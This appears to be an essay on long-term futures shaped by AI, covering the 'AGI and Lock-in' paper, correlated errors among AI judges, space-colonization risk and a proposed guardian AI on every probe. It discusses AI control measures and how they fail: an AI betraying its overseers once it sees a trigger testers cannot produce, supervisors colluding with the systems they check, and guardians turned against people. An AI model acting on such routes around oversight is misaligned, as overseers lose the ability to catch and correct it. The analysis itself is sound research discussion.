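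In his doctoral thesis on the novels, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman argues that constant self-analysis keeps the Culture from becoming an empire, and constant change keeps it from stagnating. A society that notices and corrects its mistakes could lower its hazard rate over time. But the Minds do most of the planning, so self-analysis protects people from the Minds only if people can understand and overrule them. Horza, who fights for the Idirans in *Consider Phlebas*, suspects that they can't. In a passage SuperSummary quotes, he doubts that ordinary people wanted the war "no matter how they had voted".

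Jacobs is more doubtful than Norman. He notes that all power rests with the Minds, and that Banks never explains why such wise machines failed to foresee the Chelgrian civil war. He suggests they may be good at managing people who share their language and way of life, but much worse at predicting outsiders. At the end of *Look to Windward*, the Culture sends an assassin that kills a Chelgrian with great cruelty, although nobody is there to be frightened by it. Jacobs asks what would happen if the Minds themselves became malicious.

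The Culture's AIs want to live, to understand and to enjoy their own thoughts, because other AIs designed them that way. Banks thinks such a machine would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, because that would destroy the variety that made existence interesting. This is a reason to expect curious machines to leave the galaxy intact, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind, because a curious machine could also experiment on people.

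Banks argues that the risk of conquest is low, but he mostly just assumes that the risk from the Minds is low, which is fair for a novelist. Anyone proposing a real society like the Culture would have to explain how each generation of Minds could reliably pass on its good will to the next for 10,000 years. Separate operating systems would not help if the Minds had all inherited the same mistaken idea of what is good for people.

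## Institutions preserved by AI: the case made in "AGI and Lock-in"

Banks never explained how the Culture's Minds could pass on their good will for 10,000 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that real AGI would make it possible to build an institution that keeps almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution might enforce democratic decisions or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also reverence for one religion or obedience to a particular group.

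Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the idea in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the detailed argument that his essays lacked. It is mainly about whether lock-in is feasible, with much less on how likely it is.

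### Why earlier regimes didn't last

Finnveden and colleagues list the main reasons why past governments fell, and argue that AGI could weaken or remove each of them. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die and their successors change course, whereas an AI system need not die. New technologies can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology, or once one group was so dominant that no invention could help its rivals overtake it. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems wouldn't do.

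Removing only one of these causes might achieve little. The paper cites an analysis by Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because something else would remove him. This background risk would remain, so the argument holds only if AGI deals with nearly all the causes at once.

### Storing values and applying them

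Writing preserves only a small part of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. A stored AI mind, or a digital copy of a human brain if that becomes possible, could answer such questions. An institution's founders could spend a long time explaining to an AI how to interpret their rules in difficult cases.

Computers can already store data almost perfectly by keeping extra information that lets them detect and repair random errors. They can protect long calculations by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10^20 steps to 10^26 would require only about 30% more machines per step. Copies in many places would protect the values from earthquakes and fires.

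Perfect storage doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep acting on the stored values, because it has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this might be rare, but they can't rule it out, so they propose several precautions:

- The institution often resets its AIs to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
- For an important decision, it starts several fresh copies of the original AI, briefs each in a different way, and lets them compare their conclusions.
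- Supervisors that know less about a task approve each step, so whatever changed the worker's goals is less likely to change theirs.
- Testers simulate crises and examine an AI's internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

If the copies still can't agree, the institution chooses an option that is clearly not catastrophic and keeps its AIs away from the question in future. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy.

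Testing could miss an AI that waits to betray the institution until it sees a signal that it would recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. "AGI and Lock-in" suggests supervising an AI whenever it meets such an input, or reading its intentions directly. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that people could build AGI transparent enough for this if they were willing to pay for it.

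### Holding on to power

The institution also has to survive attempts to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the great powers agreed to create it. Governments that disagreed about other things might each trust an AI to enforce a compromise, as in Plan A's handover.

Loyal AIs would do all the essential work, so strikes and mutinies couldn't bring the institution down. It could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain might use cost around $10 an hour, or almost $90,000 per person per year. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years of such progress would reduce the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000 per person. "AGI and Lock-in" suggests the institution would mainly have to stop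 people from building hugely destructive weapons and from leaving for space without permission, and it doesn't recommend watching everyone.

An institution that prevents revolution could still allow reform by obeying elections. "AGI and Lock-in" gives cybersecurity as the main reason to doubt this part of the argument, because a world with very centralised power might be vulnerable to a single hack that would do only local damage in a less centralised one.

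### How long the institution might last

"AGI and Lock-in" makes its most confident case for institutions lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could give up growth and new technology entirely in order to last that long. Over billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, the paper argues that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. It also accepts that the institution would end when the universe ran out of usable resources, or if an unexpected event disrupted the whole universe.

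These are probabilities that such an institution could exist, so someone sure that a trillion-year institution is possible could still expect most attempts to build one to fail. A 90% chance of lasting a trillion years requires a hazard rate of at most about one in 9.5 trillion a year, a million times lower than a million-year reflection would need. Either rate would be more than low enough to produce the lasting fall in risk that Thorstad doubts.

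Even an institution that had to last only a million years would need protection from natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues point out that asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, while AIs could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. This is a good reason to expect much lower risk for an institution that depends only on machines, but a utopia would also need to store or produce food to keep its people alive.

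The institution wouldn't have to be this safe from the start. It might first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last a few centuries. Suppose its hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 50 years, 0.01% for the next 500, 0.001% for the next 5,000, and so on. Each stage then carries about a 5% risk. After six stages, or roughly 5.6 million years, the institution would have a 74% chance of having survived. At this rate of improvement it could last a very long time, but not forever, because every further stage would add the same risk.

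### What extra copies can achieve

The institution relies on redundancy both to store its values and to make decisions. Suppose it keeps several copies of the AI that interprets its values, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. At the end of the year the copies vote, and the majority restores any copy that disagrees. The institution fails only if most of the copies go wrong in the same year. With five copies, and assuming that they fail independently, the chance of this is

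10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵

which is about one in 100,000. The last column of the table adds a shared fault that has a 0.01% chance each year of corrupting every copy together.

| Copies | Yearly chance that most fail independently | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | The same, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | 67% |
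| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99.999% | 90.5% |

If the failures are independent, the institution with five copies is about 800 times safer than it would be with one. More frequent votes also help. Five copies that voted every month would fail about once in 14 million years. This is why *AGI and Lock-in* can make such confident claims about storage, where small hardware errors are close to independent.

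The shared fault is 100 times less likely than the failure of any particular copy, but with nine copies it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Even a thousand copies would have only about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and practically no chance of lasting a million.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction assumes independent errors, and give the example of a meteor that destroys a whole computer. Keeping copies of the AI far apart protects against meteors, but every copy would still contain any mistake in the AI's design. Resetting an AI also doesn't remove a flaw that it had from the start. If someone found an argument that corrupted one copy, the same argument would probably work on its replacement.

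### Evidence that separate systems share faults

The standard evidence on shared faults is a 1986 experiment on human-written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million tests, six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies for independent failures.

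About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification didn't cause this mistake. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make the same mistakes in them. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misrepresented it.

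*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems, obtaining 48 working programs from five coding tools, using many different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests in a million, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs had confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points. When every possible group of three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This was a useful improvement, but the average group would have failed less than once if the failures had been independent.

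Neither experiment produced a fault common to most of the programs. No more than eight of the students' 27 programs ever failed on the same test, and 27 of the 48 AI programs never failed. A vote among all the programs in either study would therefore have been right every time. Knight and Leveson suggested that using more versions might sometimes provide the reliability an engineer needs.

But they also estimated that a million tests represented only about twenty years of use. Twenty years without a majority failure would rule out only failure rates higher than about one every seven years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. This difficulty would be extreme for the founders of an institution meant to last a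 million years.

Recent studies of AI models that make judgements are less encouraging, and judgement is what the institution would need from its AIs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. He then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

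k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so a panel of any size with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

Other studies find the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't eliminate their shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often rejected it.

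Better models may not make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models become more similar as they become more capable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if they failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote every program in the group. These findings matter because *AGI and Lock-in* suggests votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds, which might still share one basic design.

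These results don't show how often the institution would err. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, but on questions that people also disagree about. It might be obvious to any AI that someone was building a doomsday weapon. "AGI and Lock-in" also proposes voting only as a defense against drift that is effectively random, and relies on testing and supervision to catch other kinds. Still, the testers and supervisors would often be copies of the workers, so they might share the workers' blind spots. They might also cooperate with the systems they were supposed to check, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with one another.

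A builder could reduce shared faults by using AIs with different designs and training data, and by giving some of the checks to people or simple machines. The institution could also update a few copies at a time, so that a bad update didn't reach them all. But each measure makes it harder to keep every part faithful to exactly the same values.

### Old values in a new world

An institution can preserve its founders' values perfectly and still apply them badly. A rule that protects every person's vote is clear enough while each person has one body and one mind. If people could copy themselves, the institution would have to decide whether a million copies of one voter should get a million votes. Either answer might end democracy as the founders understood it. A fresh copy of the original AI could consider the question with the original values, but it would first need a description of the new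 world, and its answer might depend on who wrote the description.

"AGI and Lock-in" proposes briefing different copies of the AI in different ways and investigating any disagreements. That should catch many mistakes, but not those that all the copies make however they are briefed. Suppose a truly new dilemma arises once a century, and each time the institution has a one in 1,000 chance of settling it in a way that permanently ruins the good order. The hazard rate is then 0.001% a year. The institution would have a 99% chance of avoiding such a mistake for 1,000 years, but only about a 0.005% chance for a million.

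"AGI and Lock-in" makes its most confident claims about a stagnant society, because stopping all change would prevent new dilemmas. Stopping all change would also keep people from learning that a founding value was wrong. If the founders of such an institution had shared Aristotle's view of slavery, error correction would have preserved slavery. The paper also warns that an institution that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth when it had to.

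"AGI and Lock-in" notes that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be seriously wrong if the AIs can suffer. A society that is safe for its human citizens might then be terrible for the AIs that guard its institutions. The paper suggests that it might be feasible to design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm.

### A tyranny could last just as long

The argument applies whether an institution's values are good or bad, so stability is no reason to call a world a utopia. A dictator could use the same stored minds, loyal soldiers and surveillance as a democracy, and would probably hesitate less to use them. Finnveden and colleagues say that stable institutions could be an existential risk if they enforced bad or inflexible values.

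The technology could also make a good society less safe before anyone uses it to protect that society. Suppose a country or a world government has a 0.1% chance each year of falling to a dictator. If dictatorships last 30 years on average and the old institutions then return, people spend about 3% of the time under one. If AI makes the first dictatorship permanent, the same annual risk gives a 63% chance that it will have begun within 1,000 years.

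Cumulative risk is also the best argument for some kind of lock-in. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will eventually enter one. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent anyone from seizing power while leaving most other questions open.

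Forethought, which published the paper on its website, has since put more emphasis on keeping questions open, as in MacAskill's proposals for expiring laws and for viatopia. Both ideas reduce the harm from a founding mistake, but neither shows how a society could keep the hazard rate low enough to remain open to change for a million years.

Any approved process for changing the institution could also be used to destroy it. For example, a demagogue could win a vote that the AIs have promised to obey. If the chance of this were one in 1,000 per century, the hazard rate would again be 0.001% a year. That is low enough for a utopia meant to last 1,000 years, and probably for one meant to last 10,000, but far too high for one meant to last a million. The founders could forbid any vote that would abolish later votes, but the AIs would then have to decide which votes would do so.

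## Settling other stars: dispersal and a guardian AI on every probe

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Many writers think people should leave much sooner, because a civilisation with many homes seems harder to destroy. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, warns that taking sceptics like him too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

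Spreading out protects a civilisation against disasters that stay in one place. An asteroid can ruin a planet and a supernova can harm several star systems, but people elsewhere would survive, as they would in the Culture's scattered habitats. Other dangers might spread from where they began to every settlement, and each new colony adds a place where such a disaster could start.

### Two formulas for dispersal

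Suppose there are N colonies, and each has a chance p per century of a local disaster that destroys only that colony. If the disasters are independent, the chance that all the colonies fail in the same century is

p^N

With a 1% chance each, two colonies would both fail in only one century in 10,000, and three in one century in a million.

Now let p be the chance that a colony releases something that destroys all of them. The civilisation gets through the century only if every colony avoids this, so its chance of destruction is

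1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 colonies has an independent 1% chance per century of starting a catastrophe that destroys them all, the chance of such a catastrophe within a century is about 99.996%. The colonies would therefore have about a 0.004% chance of lasting one century, while a single planet with the same 1% risk per century would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that people have underestimated this second effect. Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, combines the two effects in a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets unless every planet fails in the same century. The table shows the results for his example, with the last column added here.

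| Settled planets | Chance per century that all fail separately | Chance per century that one destroys all | Total | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% | 37% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% | practically zero |

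The safest number of planets in this example is six. Ord says the model is overly simple and the numbers arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on those numbers. A few extra colonies remove nearly all the local risk, and colonies beyond that mostly add danger.

Ord notes that if disasters are purely local, the number of colonies needs to grow only logarithmically over time for a civilisation to have some chance of lasting forever. At his 10% local risk, a civilisation could start with two planets, have four after ten centuries, six after a hundred, and so on. It would then have about a 90% chance of never losing them all at once.

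What counts as a colony in the second formula depends more on government than on population. Ord doubts that doubling the number of people in a well-governed star system would double its chance of destroying everyone. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the risk, because any one of them could decide to neglect safety.

Some dangers fall between the two formulas. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord writes that war, disease and tyranny on one planet make the same trouble somewhat more likely on others. He thinks misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. The essay questions this because transmitting such an AI to another world also depends on the receiver. A colony could, for example, refuse to run programs from its neighbours, though it would also have to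 resist any ships they sent.

### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

Stone lists ten dangers that might end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. For each, he guesses the chance that it could happen at all and the chance that it would end the civilisation if it began.

| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that seek out and destroy life | 100% | 75% |
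| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of the particles that make up matter | 10% | 100% |
| Travel into the past | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to the fundamental constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its moral value | 10% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
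| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a disaster with no defence. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of the lower state. The bubble would change the laws of physics inside it and expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody in its path would see it coming.

The physics is very uncertain. *Destroying the universe* gives a 70% chance that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, is in a state that could decay. Left alone, the field would probably stay in that state for far longer than the present age of the universe, and the essay argues that people probably couldn't trigger this kind of decay on purpose. Forethought cites a more worrying estimate by Damon Binder of about a 25% chance that the most advanced technology possible could be used to trigger vacuum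 decay deliberately. *Vacuum Decay* reports what its authors believe is the first structured survey of experts on the question, but only 20 physicists took part.

Stone based his 50% on that survey. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the experts were much more confident that vacuum decay was possible in principle than that technology could cause it. Stone answered that advanced enough technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

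Several of Stone's other figures are closer to placeholders than estimates. He gives most of the speculative physics a 10% chance but writes that a conservative figure would be more like 1%. He also assumes he has found fewer than half of the real dangers and compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to foresee how AI might cause a collapse.

Stone thinks it is extremely likely that at least one danger on the list is real and deadly enough. Multiplying the two figures in each row and treating the rows as independent gives a 99.6% chance of this. But most of that comes from machines, superintelligence and aliens, and all three depend on whether attackers have the advantage in space. Finnveden thinks defenders have it, because an attacker has to concentrate a huge amount of energy on a small, distant target that the defender can keep moving unpredictably. Stone has since come to think defenders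 probably have the advantage.

Even if defence wins, Stone's figures for the six dangers from exotic physics give a 71% chance that a colony could destroy the others. With Binder's 25% for vacuum decay and 1% for each of the other five, the chance falls to 28%, nearly all of it from vacuum decay. That is still high enough to matter to anyone planning to settle a galaxy, but it leaves a good chance that no colony could ever destroy the others in this way.

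Stone goes further and argues that if such a disaster is possible, it is practically certain to happen eventually, because many star systems would each have some chance of causing it over billions of years. This follows only if the risk per system stays above some minimum. As with a single world, the total could remain small if the risk fell fast enough, but here it would have to fall both over time and as the number of systems grew. Ord thinks humanity might get its total risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries without too much difficulty. Dividing that 1% among 100 billion settled systems leaves each with one chance in 10 trillion per century, and he is much less sure that humanity could make the risk per system that low.

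### What the guardian would do

Several readers of Stone's essay expected AI to solve the problem. One suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law, and Finnveden thinks very capable AIs will probably arrive long before large-scale settlement and have plenty of time to find a solution. Stone replied that a first mission could leave before anyone had built superintelligence. In his view, any system of government that follows the settlers would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, see anyone who took one, and have the power to stop them, which he says "basically" describes God.

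In August 2026, Forethought proposed something like this, expanding the Plan A supplement's idea of a guardian on every probe. It calls this superintelligence a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a separate proposal with a similar name, and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering much the same idea in 2022.

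Forethought wants the guardians to be local because a distant government would act too late. If one group conquered a galaxy, the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than intervene. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

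The guardian would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The code might also limit races to claim new territory, since settlers could waste huge amounts of energy trying to get there first. Each colony would otherwise govern itself as it liked.

To enforce the code, the guardian would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth and how people used computing power. If anyone built a new superintelligence, the guardian would make sure it either shared the guardian's aims or couldn't interfere with them. Every probe leaving for another system would have to carry a copy of the guardian, so every settled system would have one.

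Guardian AIs could also make trade possible over great distances. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to run computations that the other values. Without a guardian to check that both comply, the person on Earth might keep the bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated from the start.

A guardian AI has to travel with the first probe that could win a race for territory or set off a galaxy-wide disaster. Forethought warns that a guardian sent later might never catch up, or might find a colony strong enough to resist it. Slow probes that can't copy themselves would be harmless. Stone thinks later ships could probably overtake an early, slow mission, but Stone would still prefer to avoid interstellar travel until the problem is solved.

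### How reliable the guardians must be

Forethought wants each guardian to work "with 100% reliability". A footnote explains that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. Elsewhere the post speaks of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10^15 systems. Suppose a failure in any of them would destroy them all. To keep the chance of this to 1% over a million years, each guardian's yearly chance of failing can be at most

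0.01 / (10^15 × 10^6) = 10^−23

A civilisation with one planet could meet the same target with a rate of one in 100 million a year.

No test could confirm a failure rate of 10^−23 per guardian per year. By the rule of thumb for periods without an event, confirming it would take about 3 × 10^23 years of combined operation without a failure. Even if all 10^15 guardians were already running, they would need 300 million years, and any failure in that time could end civilization.

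Confidence would therefore have to come from the design. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and formally verified software might make near-perfect reliability possible. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, but it can't show that the specification is right. Like the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, a guardian's designers could overlook something, in this case a way to destroy the universe.

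Writing the specification would be hard even for known dangers. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's team accepts that advanced AI might need considerable reflection to define the exact limits of torture and slavery. A ban on suffering would also require an account of which experiences are bad for the beings that have them, including artificial minds very unlike people.

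The calculation may be too strict, because a guardian's breakdown would cause a wider disaster only if someone in that system then set one off. If one breakdown in a million led to such a disaster, the acceptable failure rate for each guardian would be 10^−17 a year. Forethought also wants the level of enforcement to depend on the danger. A few people avoiding their taxes wouldn't threaten anyone's survival, but surveillance to prevent vacuum decay would have to be extremely robust.

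Ord suggests reducing the number of places that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Some systems might be uninhabited and only collect energy. People elsewhere might live happily with simple technology, or in virtual worlds that gave them no control over the machinery outside. If only one system in a billion had dangerous capabilities, the required rate would rise from 10^−23 to 10^−14 a year. That is still extremely low, and someone would have to stop the other systems from acquiring those capabilities.

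Ord also points out that the actual probability of failure has to be tiny, but people don't have to be as certain of that as these numbers might suggest. If they were 90% sure that it was tiny, they could be nearly 90% sure of surviving.

One reader of Forethought's post would rather humanity learn from experience before leaving the solar system. It could increase each person's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat. The reader counts about seven further steps before people would receive their full shares of the Sun's energy. This approach could reveal many ordinary failures while they were still easy to repair, but it could never come close to testing for a failure rate of one in 10^23 years. It would also miss problems that appear only when settlements are too far apart to consult one another.

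### Identical guardians or different ones

The rate of 10^−23 assumes that guardians fail independently, but exact copies would share their faults. If every guardian used the same design, and that design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that any guardian had the flaw would be 1% however many copies there were. Extra copies would still multiply the risk from accidents and from criminals who each try something different, and would give people more chances to find any flaw.

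Forethought acknowledges that if all the guardians were identical, a bug that turned them against people could end civilisation everywhere, because they would be stronger than everyone in every settlement. Using several designs would reduce this risk, but each further design would make it more likely that one contained a flaw that let a system destroy all the others.

Both dispersal formulas apply here, with designs in place of colonies. Suppose there are ten designs, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaw makes guardians oppress the people around them, everyone suffers only if all ten designs have it, a chance of 10^−20. If the flaw lets someone trigger vacuum decay, one flawed design is enough, and the chance rises from 1% with a single design to 9.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

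A builder might get some of both benefits by putting several guardian designs in every system and letting any of them block a dangerous project. If three guardians each had an independent 1% chance of missing a danger, all three would miss it one time in a million. But separately written programs tend to share faults, as Knight and Leveson found, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Any guardian with a veto could also block harmless projects, and guardians that disagreed might fight one another.

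Copying could also spread tampering. If each guardian made two copies, reaching 10^15 systems would take about 50 rounds of copying. Error correction could catch random damage, but if someone deliberately altered an early guardian without being noticed, a large share of the later ones would inherit the change.

### Changing the rules

Forethought wants guardians to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, perhaps after a universal vote, and to share warnings about newly discovered ways to destroy the universe. Rules and warnings sent from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so guardians there would be enforcing very old decisions.

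Even at the speed of light, a warning about vacuum decay would travel barely faster than the decay itself. If the people who discovered how to trigger it did so at once, only their own guardian AI could save everyone, and it would have to recognise the danger without outside help. Forethought doesn't expect such warnings to be needed, because people would probably learn which disasters are possible before they left the solar system. It suggests they might delay expansion until their technology is close to its limits. That makes sense, but Earth would have to stay safe throughout the wait.

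Updates could themselves be dangerous. Anyone who could forge one might disarm every guardian that received it.

Forethought calls the plan a lock-in event. The code could prevent moral progress if it were too broad or too hard to change, and would leave loopholes if it were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection. It thinks the proposal may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe, because the plan leaves most decisions to each colony. People would have much less freedom under a single wise AI that made every important decision.

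Even a narrow code could require extensive surveillance. The guardian has to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch probes or weaken its control, and it might have to watch every large industrial site in the system. The smaller a dangerous project could be, the further this surveillance would reach into private life. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of a star, the guardian could ignore people's homes, but if a weapon could fit in a basement, people would have little privacy.

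Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because a system that finds terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build secure AI with a precisely limited job. Without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. This condition is sensible, but meeting it requires proof that the guardian would do nothing else, as well as proof that it would enforce the code.

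### When the guardians could switch off

The expansion of the universe might eventually make the guardians unnecessary. Distant galaxies are moving apart, and in time light from one will no longer be able to reach another, so a disaster in one couldn't spread to the rest. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off at that point, once people had settled every system they could reach. Most people might live after that, in which case only a small fraction would ever be under surveillance.

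In a comment on Stone's essay, Jelle Donders estimates that it will take 100 to 150 billion years for the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to be cut off from the rest of the universe. To keep the risk from 10^15 systems to 1% for 100 billion years, each guardian would need a yearly failure rate of about 10^−28, a hundred thousand times lower than the rate needed for a million years. Even then, the galaxies within the Local Group would stay within reach of one another, because gravity holds them together.

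Donders first suggested that fast probes could escape much sooner, because two leaving in opposite directions would separate at nearly twice the speed of light. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds don't add this way. Two probes that each leave home at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it as measured from either probe, so a signal from one can still catch the other. Donders agreed that a disaster spreading at light speed would leave survivors only in a thin shell at the outer edge until expansion separated the settlements.

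The guardians would have no authority over aliens, so some risk would remain even if every guardian worked perfectly. Stone points out that if vacuum decay is possible, another civilisation could cause it too, and a bubble could already be on its way. That none has arrived so far is weak evidence that none is coming, because nobody would survive to observe its arrival.

Once the galaxies had separated, dispersal would protect the civilisation again. If it were spread across a thousand isolated regions, it would end only if every one of them failed, so some would probably last for a very long time. Dispersal wouldn't make any particular region safe, and Forethought acknowledges that switching off the guardians would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering.
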